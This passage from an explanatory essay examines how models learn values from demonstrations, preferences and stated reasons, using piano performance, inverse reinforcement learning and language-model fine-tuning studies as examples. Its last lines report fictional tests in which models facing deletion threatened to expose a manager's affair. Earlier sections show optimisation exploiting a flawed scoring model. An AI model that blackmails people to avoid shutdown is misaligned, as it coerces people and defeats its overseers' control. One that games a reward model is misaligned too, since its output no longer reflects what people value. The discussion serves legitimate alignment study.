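Zhang, Liang and Dixon (2024), in *From Audio Encoders to Piano Judges*, collected 1,694 recordings by beginners, advanced students and famous pianists. They trained a small network to identify which of two recordings came from the higher level. It worked from the output of a larger pretrained network, and they tested four of these. The best reached 93.5 per cent accuracy before any extra training on piano music. Jukebox, which was trained to generate music, came last at 84.5 per cent, but still beat the 75.9 per cent from a plain picture of the sound's frequencies.

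The evidence doesn't show that generating music is poor preparation for judging it. Jukebox learned from 1.2 million songs of all kinds, not from playing piano scores, and the researchers appear to have used only the part of it that compresses sound. As they point out, the skill levels also differed in repertoire and recording conditions, so a network could do well by associating easier pieces and noisier rooms with beginners. When they tested the trained network on 137 contestants from the 2015 Chopin competition, all highly skilled, they found accurate assessment much harder.

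Zhou and colleagues used a single network for both playing and judging. They started with Aria, a model pretrained on piano music in MIDI form, and trained it to play and to produce the embeddings described earlier.

The embeddings did better than various baselines on the judging tasks. But part of the training also used labels from conservatoire students to place performances by players of similar skill closer together, and the full objective weights the embeddings eight times as heavily as playing. The results are therefore evidence that one model can both play and judge, but they don't establish whether learning to play helped it judge.

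To answer that, a researcher could start with a network trained only to predict how pianists play, with no labels of skill or quality. Experts would compare pairs of performances of the same passage, played on the same piano by pianists who were not in the training data. The researcher would keep only pairs in which both performances were equally typical, since otherwise the network could match the experts' choices just by picking the more typical performance.

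The researcher could first check whether the network assigns a higher probability to the performance the experts prefer. If it doesn't, it might still contain the relevant information. To find out, the researcher could freeze the network, train a linear formula to predict the verdicts from its internal numbers, and test the formula on new pieces. Repeating this with an untrained network and with one trained only on scores would show how much of the formula's accuracy came from learning to play. Two hundred test pairs would be enough to distinguish 60 per cent accuracy from guessing.

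Success would show that the network contained information about quality, but not that it used this information when it played. To test this, the researcher could shift the internal numbers in the direction the formula associates with better playing, have the network perform, and ask experts whether its playing had improved.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment with a performance model. The closest studies either add skill labels during training or use networks that never learned to play from a score.

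### Tuning a model on preferences

The obvious way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to train a model on recordings first and then adjust it with verdicts. Listeners compare pairs of its performances, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the performance model to earn higher scores. Developers of language models do this routinely, but there seems to be no published example for expressive piano performance. *Pianist Transformer* collected listeners' preferences but used them only to test the finished model.

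The KTH project comes closest to this approach, but Frydén did the scoring instead of a model, and a researcher made the adjustments by hand. Automating Frydén's role would raise several problems.

Verdicts are slow to collect. Jiang's instructors took two to three hours to rate 83 short recordings, or about two minutes each. At that rate, four instructors would need a total of around 120 hours to rate 1,000 performances. Verdicts also provide far less information than recordings. A choice between two performances gives one yes-or-no answer, while one recording of the Vienna project's Chopin étude excerpt gives a time, a velocity and a duration for each of some 450 notes. A written comment that identifies the bar and the fault, like those the NeuroPiano teachers wrote, would give a learner much more information than a choice does.

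Experts also differ, and averaging their ratings takes even more of their time. In Jiang's study, the share of recording pairs that two instructors put in the same order, ignoring ties, ranged from about three-quarters to about nine-tenths, depending on the instructors. Amateurs cost less and did reasonably well in the study, but they were rating performances of beginners' pieces. They also mentioned the balance between the hands much less often than the instructors did, so a model trained on amateurs' ratings might never learn to take it into account.

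The most serious problem arises when a model optimises the score, because a scoring model is reliable only for performances like those that people rated, and optimisation tends to produce different ones. In an invented example, listeners rate performances that slow down by up to 10 per cent at the end of a phrase, and they prefer the slower endings. A scoring model that fits a straight line to their ratings will keep giving higher scores to slower endings, even when the slowing becomes excessive.

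| Slowing at the end of the phrase | Predicted rating out of 10 | Listeners' actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 6 | 6 |
| 20% | 7 | 6 |
| 30% | 8 | 5 |
| 40% | 9 | 3 |

A model trained to raise the predicted rating would slow down by 40 per cent or more and get steadily worse. A neural network can fit a curve instead of a line, but its predictions for performances nobody has rated would still be guesses. Ratings from RenCon could cause a similar error with loudness. Entries with a wider range of velocities tended to score higher, so a model could widen the range well beyond what a pianist would use.

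Imitation limits this kind of damage because it penalises a model for playing unlike the recordings. Trainers could keep some of that penalty while tuning the model on preferences, but if they keep too much, the model can't move towards an unusual interpretation that listeners would prefer.

They could also ask the listeners for new ratings. Anyone who heard the version with 40 per cent slowing would mark it down, and the scoring model could learn from that rating. The Stockholm group worked this way throughout, with Frydén hearing each revision before the next one. But he was revising a few dozen rules, and a large network can generate more performances in an afternoon than he could have heard in a year.

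## Inferring what someone values from what they do

There are many recordings but few expert verdicts, so it would be useful to infer an expert's preferences from recordings alone. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

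A reward function is more useful than a copy of the behaviour because it also applies to situations nobody has demonstrated. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The rate has varied so little that we can't tell directly from past behaviour what Danes would do under a lower tax. Economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate their choices under lower taxes. Similarly, a program with a reward function that captured a pianist's aims could plan how to play a passage unlike anything in her recordings, and could rank other people's performances.

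### Why many rewards fit

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pose the problem in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward R for each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the inverse problem, the program is given the expert's policy and everything in the decision process except R. It has to find a reward function for which no other policy would do better than the expert's.

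Suppose that the expert always takes action 1. (We can number the actions separately in each state to make this true.) Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities for action 1, and Pₐ the table for some other action. The value V of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows:

V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a set of lecture slides, action 1 is best exactly when it leads to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. That means P₁V ≥ PₐV, and substituting for V gives

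(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Every reward function that meets this condition explains the behaviour perfectly. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds whatever the expert did. It also holds for any constant reward c, because every state is then worth c/(1 − γ) and no action leads to a better state than another. Both cases describe someone who is indifferent to every outcome and so might do anything, including what the expert did.

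Less extreme rewards are ambiguous too. Suppose a pianist is free to play each beat steady or broad, and she always chooses broad. The condition reduces to R(broad) ≥ R(steady). Rewards of 1 for broad and 0 for steady satisfy it, but so do 100 and 99, or 5 and 5. If she prefers one, her playing shows which, but not how strongly she prefers it.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the expert's policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin, and preferring small rewards, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. If rewards can range from −1 to 1, the widest margin comes from assigning a reward of 1 to broad beats and −1 to steady ones, even if the pianist barely cares which she plays. This produces a single answer, but nothing in her playing supports it over the others.

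### Maximum entropy

People are also inconsistent, so an observed policy is rarely optimal for any interesting reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person chooses better options more often, but not always. The probability of a whole sequence of choices, or path, is

P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Training adjusts the weights until the model's paths have the same average features as the expert's. Many distributions would match those averages, and this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads the probability as evenly as the match allows. It therefore adds no preferences beyond those the averages require.

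With this assumption, we can infer how strong a preference is from how often the pianist acts on it. If the pianist broadens 80 per cent of phrase endings and plays the rest steadily, the difference in reward is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A reward of zero no longer fits, because it would imply an even split.

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on about 9,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, training a model on a fifth of them and testing it on the other 7,403. The route the model rated most likely shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 per cent for the route with the shortest expected time. The drivers evidently cared about more than speed, or at least behaved as if they did.

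For judging performances, though, the formula has an awkward consequence. Taking logarithms gives

reward of path = log P(path) + log Z

so the highest reward goes to whatever the expert is most likely to do. A reward function fitted closely to many pianists' recordings would rank performances by how typical they are, just as a likelihood does. Restricting the reward to a few well-chosen features might help, but then someone has to choose them.

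A program can also perform well without finding the right reward. If the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, a program that matches the expert's average for each feature earns as much reward as the expert does, whatever the weights are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore separate two uses of the method. A wrong reward function is acceptable when the goal is only good imitation and it helps, but not when the goal is to learn what a person values.

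### Rewards that agree until the situation changes

Even with the maximum-entropy assumption and unlimited data, some ambiguity remains when a person makes a series of choices over time. The table shows two reward functions, without discounting, for a pianist building up to a climax.

| Event | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| She starts the build-up | 0 | 10 |
| She carries it through to the climax | 10 | 0 |
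| She abandons it | 0 | −10 |

Carrying the build-up through earns a total of 10 under either function, and abandoning it earns 0, so both predict the same playing. But in a new piece where the composer breaks the music off before the climax, starting the build-up earns 10 under B and 0 under A. A program that had learned B would therefore play the build-up even though no climax follows.

Reward B differs from A by a potential, a bonus that is added when the program reaches a state and subtracted when it leaves. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that expert behaviour determines the reward except for a potential of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, which can include continuous quantities such as tempo.

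Observing the expert in other situations can reduce this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. But the environments have to differ in the right way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reports that even unlimited feedback in one environment may leave open which reward would work in another. A piece that breaks off early would distinguish the two functions in the table, but a hundred more pieces with ordinary climaxes would not.

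### Planners and rewards

All these results assume that the expert is rational, or makes mistakes at random. Real mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow for this by treating behaviour as the output of a planner applied to a reward:

behaviour = p(R)

The planner p covers everything that turns what a person wants, R, into what they do, including skill, false beliefs and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, but absurd pairs of p and R still fit the behaviour perfectly.

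| Planner | Reward | What this would mean for a pianist |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and happens to play this way |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she did, 0 for anything else | She wanted every note exactly as she played it |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she did, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she plays and always does the worst thing she can |

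Plain imitation in effect assumes that the performer wanted every note as she played it, including the ones she missed. Sensible explanations of her playing also have absurd counterparts that predict the same behaviour. If we reverse the true reward and pair it with a planner that pursues the opposite of any reward it is given, the two reversals cancel.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. All three explanations in the table are close to that minimum because each adds only a few lines to that program. The reversed version of the true explanation is only slightly longer than the true one.

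The true explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information. If the true explanation takes 1,000 more bits than an absurd one, and each bit halves an explanation's initial probability, the absurd explanation starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the true one.

They present this last step as a conjecture, supported by evidence that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what counts as rational. The argument about reversed rewards doesn't depend on it. Both arguments depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. A language could have a one-character command for the right answer, but designing that language would require already knowing the answer.

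People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they go wrong, which they call normative assumptions. Their result shows that an observer needs some such assumptions but not how many, so a few modest ones might be enough.

### The leap

Suppose a pianist always delays slightly before a wide leap. She may like how the delay sounds, or she may prefer to play in time but need the extra moment to reach the note. The values in the table are invented, and the delay always gives her enough time to hit the right note.

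| | She likes the delay | The leap is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a delayed right note | 10 | 7 |
| Value of a right note in time | 7 | 10 |
| Value of a wrong note | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of the right note if she plays in time | 100% | 50% |
| Average value of trying to play in time | 7 | 5 |
| What she does | delays | delays |
| Her verdict on a clean version in time | worse than the delay | better than the delay |

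A pianist may delay a note because she likes the delay or because the leap to that note is hard. Her recordings would be the same in either case, and so would a model trained on them. If the leap is the reason, the model has learned a limitation of the human arm rather than her taste, and it will reproduce the delay even on a computer-controlled piano, which doesn't have that limitation. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of constraints the model leaves out. If the model leaves out the difficulty of the leap, the learned reward would represent it as a preference for delays.

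A researcher could settle the question by asking her which of two synthesised versions she preferred, both with the right notes and identical except for the delay. If she heard the pair ten times in random order and chose the same version at least nine times, guessing would be an unlikely explanation, since it would produce such a result only about 2 per cent of the time.

Her answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too. A perverse planner could make her name the version she liked less. But trusting her answer requires a much weaker assumption than trusting her playing, because she can say which version she prefers without having to play anything.

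But she may have come to like the delay after years of hearing pianists delay before leaps, even if it began as a necessity. Her answer would then be correct about her present taste without explaining where it came from. The KTH group's rules include effects around leaps that an expert kept after listening to synthesised performances, so difficulty probably doesn't fully explain what real pianists do.

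Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to suggest that a person's reasoning is another source of evidence about what they value. Alice calls Bob's bet, either because she wants his money and thinks her cards are better, or because she wants him to win and thinks, from the way he is playing, that he has the stronger hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would show which she wants. However, an observer would have to know what each part of the reasoning refers to, which is far harder in a brain than in a labelled computer program.

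### Copying the wrong cue

A model can also learn the wrong cue for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive from a human driver's camera images, which include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. When the program drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for pedestrians. A program trained on images without the dashboard has to learn from the road, and it drives better.

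De Haan and colleagues created the same problem in simple control tasks and video games by showing the learner the expert's previous action. The learner then needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed altogether. In Pong, seeing the previous action reduced the learner's error on held-out demonstrations but made it play worse.

They also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving simulation. A model that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when the models drove, the one with the history needed 2.94 interventions on average, compared with 1.30 for the other, and had 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. As with squared error in music, the model that matched the demonstrations better performed worse.

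A performance model that generates one beat at a time could make a similar mistake. Pianists usually slow down over several beats, so one slow beat is a good predictor of another. A model that relied on this cue could play one beat slowly by chance and then keep slowing down for no musical reason. The model that learned to play Magaloff's high notes loudly also relied on the wrong cue, since he was probably bringing out the melody.

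To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues train a network on many random subsets of its n inputs, so that it can act on any of the 2ⁿ combinations. They then either ask the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between combinations, or let the network act on different combinations and see which earns the most reward. In the driving example, a researcher could switch on the brake light on an empty road and see whether the human driver brakes.

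*GABRIL* (2025) trains the imitator with data on where the human was looking. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each kind of confusion has so far needed its own fix, apart from the laborious option of repeatedly asking the expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one kind works for another.

A program that learns from verdicts can still reward the wrong features. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a program learned rewards from people's choices between pairs of attempts, and this happened even with many choices. If every delayed version of the leap were also quieter, a program could infer that the pianist liked quiet notes. The versions should therefore differ only in the delay.

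Even a model with no causal confusion could correctly identify the leap as the only trigger for the delay without determining whether the pianist likes the delay.

### Assumptions about error

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to supply the missing assumptions by modelling how people make mistakes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for attention. It assumes that a person plans with a simplified picture of the situation, and estimates the attentional biases that make the observed behaviour most probable.

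For the leap, the model of error would be an estimate of how often the pianist hits the note in time. Call this q, and let v be the value she places on a right note in time. If a delayed right note is worth 7 and a wrong note 0, she will delay whenever

q × v is less than 7

An observer who assumes that she never misses (q = 1) will conclude that v is below 7, so she must prefer the delay. If she really misses half the time, any v below 14 fits, including the 10 in the table. The observer is then wrong to be confident, because what she does is consistent with either preference.

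Skalse and Abate study how much such errors matter in general. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. At 0.5, the two are nearly unrelated. They prove that for the standard models of behaviour, a tiny error in the assumed effects of actions, or in how much the person is assumed to discount the future, can lead to a difference of about 0.5. These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of behaviour produced more accurate rewards.

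An observer can also learn how people err by watching them pursue goals they have been given. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards so that it can predict the reward behind new behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. A researcher could similarly ask pianists to play many leaps strictly in time and record how late they were. If this pianist was just as late when trying to be on time, her usual delay would more likely be due to difficulty.

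The method works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in the training examples as they do later. It also needs examples in which the goal is known. These are easy to arrange for leaps and robot arms, but much harder when the goal is what someone wants from a career or a friendship.

### Other players, other settings, other questions

Observing more pianists would help if they differed in the relevant way. If those with larger hands delayed the high note less, that would suggest the delay comes from the difficulty of the leap. If everyone delayed equally, they might share a taste, a limitation, or a habit learned from a teacher. Changing the setting is more informative, for example by having the pianist play the passage more slowly or take the high note with her other hand. If the delay disappeared when the leap became easy, that would suggest she had needed it, although a delay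 that remained could still be habit.

Skalse and Abate show that no amount of behaviour observed in one environment can guarantee that the inferred reward will work in every other. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation cannot work out what that person values without some assumption about their errors. Observing varied settings therefore helps only with such an assumption, for example that performers make fewer mistakes on easier leaps.

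Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about people who misperceive outcomes. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and learns which to prefer. Suppose that an option really succeeds half the time, but that the user recognises only 90 per cent of its successes and mistakes 30 per cent of its failures for successes. The user then perceives a success rate of

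0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6

An unbiased user whose option really succeeded 60 per cent of the time would show exactly the same pattern of choices. Someone who saw the choices but not the outcomes could only guess which user was biased, however long they watched.

An observer who can intervene may do better. Biechy and colleagues consider a user with confirmation bias, who tends to dismiss failures of an option they already believe in. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will abandon it, but the biased user will probably keep choosing it. This test can't detect the bias of a user who sometimes misses successes but always recognises failures, because forced failures look the same to them as to an unbiased user. Biechy and colleagues also leave open whether watching alone could ever reveal confirmation bias.

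Both the leap and these simulated users show that an observer can learn more from a well-chosen question than from any number of recordings. But the observer has to know the competing explanations to choose a question for which they predict different answers.

### Where the analogy with music is weak

We know the pianist wants to play the piece well, but not how she thinks it should go. When we infer people's values more generally, we may also be unsure what they want. A person who says they want to stop smoking but smokes every day may value smoking more than they admit, or may value stopping and keep failing, just as a pianist may delay a note because she likes the delay or because the leap to it is hard. The pianist can compare two short clips, with and without the delay. The smoker can't compare two possible lives that way, and their answer may depend on when and how someone asks. Armstrong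 and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

Mistakes about values can also be far more serious. A model that misreads the leap plays one note late, but a system that manages someone's medical care according to the wrong reward could do permanent harm. Such a system could also change the behaviour it learns from, whereas a performance model can't influence the recordings Magaloff made in 1989. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a program that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

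The stakes also limit which tests researchers can run. They can ask a pianist to try a leap fifty times, even if half the attempts miss, but it would be hard to justify measuring someone's bias by deliberately making their decisions about money or health fail.

Finally, expert musicians' judgments about performances carry some authority. These experts disagree, but the instructors in Jiang's study put most pairs of recordings in the same order, and a researcher can at least look for judges in conservatoires and on competition juries. No qualification makes someone an expert on how other people should live. Most people agree that cruelty is wrong, probably more firmly than music teachers agree about how to play a piece, but a system that acted on human values would also have to deal with questions on which people disagree.

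Failures in music should therefore carry over to human values more readily than successes. If perfect recordings can't reveal whether a pianist likes a delay, records of what people buy or click on are unlikely to reveal what they want from life. A method that did identify her preference might not carry over if it depended on having a clear goal and a competent judge. Values are easier to learn in one respect, because people constantly argue about right and wrong and have written down many of their reasons, while pianists can seldom explain why they shape a phrase as they do.

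## Language models trained on examples, preferences and reasons

Developers of language models face the same question as builders of performance models, but about human values instead of musical taste. They pre-train a network to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The network can then continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse harmful requests, so it needs further training.

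Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to copy good answers, so it is a form of imitation learning. Preference training rewards the answers that people, or programs trained on people's choices, rate more highly. Developers can also train a model on text that explains why one answer is better than another.

### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023, ChatGPT was well ahead of the language models that anyone could download. Several groups tried to catch up by fine-tuning those models on ChatGPT's answers, and some announced that they had nearly succeeded. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues examined what these imitation models learn. They collected about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They then trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion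 parameters on different amounts of this material.

About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged roughly 70 per cent of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The researchers also tested the models on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. ChatGPT generated the targeted examples, which were 6,000 short questions and answers like those in Natural Questions.

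| Model | No imitation | Broad collection of ChatGPT's answers | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

Imitating ChatGPT on a broad collection of examples made the models worse at factual questions. The targeted examples closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger model and ChatGPT. Imitation worked for the task the examples covered, but the broad collection brought no improvement on the other benchmarks the researchers tried, including coding, and adding more of it didn't help.

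The crowd workers were responding largely to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original model also used a list 13 per cent of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81 per cent of the time. ChatGPT used a list again in 83 per cent of cases when it answered a second time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 per cent for the original model to 98 per cent for the copy. In one example, a copy explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

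The raters in this experiment approved of answers they weren't equipped to check, much as a general audience in the listening tests missed faults that trained pianists heard. The experiment is better evidence about raters than about a model's evaluative judgment, which is different from its factual knowledge. A model could have excellent standards for an answer and still not know who won a particular match.

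Imitation was more successful at reducing toxic language, a result that is also closer to the question of values. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid such language and decline some requests. The copies became less toxic too, although they had seen only ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation effectively passes on this kind of behaviour when the underlying model is already strong. They measured toxicity with a standard set of prompts, so the result doesn't show how the copies would handle a case where the usual refusal was wrong.

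### A thousand good answers

In the same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *LIMA* that very few examples could be enough. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts paired with answers, with no preference training. Of these, 750 came from online forums and how-to articles. The researchers wrote 200 themselves and took the remaining 50 from an existing collection of tasks.

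Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with other models' answers. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and in 65 per cent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model that had received preference training. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, while later training "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. On this view, the pre-trained network can already write like a helpful expert, a troll or a spammer, and training on the thousand examples determines which of these it writes like.

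The comparisons are open to Gudibande and colleagues' objection, since crowd workers may have rewarded LIMA's style. The researchers also inspected 50 answers themselves, rating 25 excellent and finding that 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. They then looked at answers to 20 prompts unlike anything in the training examples, and 4 failed. That is a similar rate, but with only 20 prompts the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 44 per cent.

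Human judgment also shaped LIMA through the choice of training examples. For the answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, the researchers took the top-rated answer to each question and required a score of at least 10 from users' votes. They then removed answers of the wrong length or style. In a test with a smaller model, skipping the quality and style filters lowered the score of its answers by about half a point on a six-point scale.

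The researchers again used their own judgment to decide when to stop training LIMA. Perplexity, the usual measure, reflects how well a model predicts held-out text, but they found that it did not track the quality of LIMA's answers. They instead chose a version by comparing several by hand on 50 prompts. Researchers who measured piano performances against a recording similarly found that squared error did not track the quality of the performances.

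### Testing the hypothesis

Other groups soon found further support for the hypothesis. Some adapted a pre-trained model by changing only a few of its parameters, and others used a well-designed prompt with no training. However, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that these results show only that superficial methods work to some degree. That study set out to measure how much of what a fully trained assistant has learned is superficial, which the earlier results don't show.

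The hypothesis was also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) observes that supporters had measured different things, such as the number of examples and the number of changed parameters, and that critics had exploited undefined terms like "knowledge" and "capabilities". It proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures something's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this definition, fine-tuning is superficial if a short program can turn the pre-trained model into one that performs well.

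Even if the hypothesis is right, LIMA doesn't show that a thousand demonstrations can teach judgment. Before anyone fine-tunes a language model, it has already been trained on reviews, arguments, apologies, court rulings and advice columns, which contain countless verdicts and people's reasons for them. If LIMA can judge what makes an answer good, it probably learned most of that from this earlier text, and the thousand examples brought it out. Pre-training also helped Pianist Transformer a great deal, but its data contained scores and performances, with no judgments of which performances were good.

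### Copying solutions and checking answers

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares imitation, in the form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with learning from verdicts, in the form of reinforcement learning (RL), using two tasks whose rules the researchers could change. In the first task, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

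Suppose the cards are a jack, an 8, a 3 and a 2. Under the training rule, one solution is

10 + 8 + 3 × 2 = 24

With the jack worth 11, the same formula gives 25, and the model has to find something else, such as

11 + 8 + 3 + 2 = 24

The prompt states the rule each time, so a model that reads it has everything it needs.

In the second task, the model followed walking directions through a city. It learned to give its moves as compass directions, then had to use left and right instead. Each task had a text-only version and a version with pictures.

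Chu and colleagues first trained a model with 11 billion parameters on examples. They then trained one copy on more examples and another by reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing for each. In reinforcement learning, a program checked whether each answer was right, gave the model the result, and let it try again. The table shows the percentage of card games solved, or of individual navigation steps that were correct, after the rules changed.

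| Task | Starting point | After more examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in words | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, with pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, in words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Training on more examples made the model worse every time. In the navigation task, it failed almost completely, presumably because it kept answering with compass directions. Reinforcement learning improved every score, though only by a few points in the card game. The results were similar when the appearance changed. When the model trained on New York routes was tested on other cities, reinforcement learning raised its score from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent, while more examples lowered it to 11.1 per cent.

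Both copies trained under a single rule, so a lack of variety can't be the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning may mostly adjust answers the model already produces, while imitation may overwrite more of its earlier abilities by making it match someone else's solutions word for word.

The model still needed to imitate examples first. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained model, every run failed because the model rambled and the checker could not find an answer to reward. They note that other researchers managed without this step using a different pre-trained model. Training on the examples for too long also caused problems that reinforcement learning could not fix.

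A follow-up, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), looks for the explanation in the training data and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the examples. It also cites work in which fairly small models trained to reason from a stronger model's solutions sometimes did better than those trained with reinforcement learning. The title of Chu and colleagues' paper is therefore too sweeping. Imitation led to memorizing on their tasks and with their examples, but better examples may have a different effect.

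Their result is also hard to transfer to values, because the verdicts were always correct. A program can check whether an equation makes 24, and it can do this for millions of equations. Nobody has a checker that reliable for whether an answer is kind or fair, or for musical phrasing.

### One value, taught in three ways

An invented case shows what each kind of training material contributes. An order from a supplier will be late, and an employee asks a language model to write an email that hides the delay from the client. The developers want the model to write an honest email instead.

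An example answer consists of the request and the honest email. Training on it makes the model more likely to write that email in that situation, and similar emails in similar situations. The example doesn't show what was wrong with the email the employee asked for.

A preference compares two emails, one honest and one misleading. Developers usually fit a scoring model that predicts people's choices with the formula

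P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If people choose the honest email 90 per cent of the time, the two scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2. This difference reflects how consistently people prefer the honest email, which the example did not show. But if the honest email was also longer and more polite, the scoring model may learn to reward length or politeness.

A stated reason might be that the client will plan around the delivery date and lose money if it is wrong.

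The difference matters in a new case, such as when someone planning a surprise party asks for an email that will keep a friend from finding out. Both the example and the preference fit a rule against ever hiding information, and a model that had learned this rule would refuse to help. The reason supports writing the email, since the friend loses nothing by not knowing.

| Training material | What it adds | What it leaves open |
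|---|---|---|
| Example answer | what to do here | why, and whether something else would have been just as good |
| Preference | which of two answers is better, and how consistently people think so | which difference between them mattered |
| Stated reason | which feature of the situation mattered | whether the reason is complete, and what to do when it conflicts with another |

The pianist who delays before a leap could explain why in a single sentence, while no number of recordings can settle the question. But much of people's judgment is tacit, and they may sincerely give wrong reasons. A model trained on a wrong reason would learn the wrong principle and apply it consistently.

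### Teaching Claude reasons

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared these kinds of material directly. They had found that Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model working through a company's email learns that a manager is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

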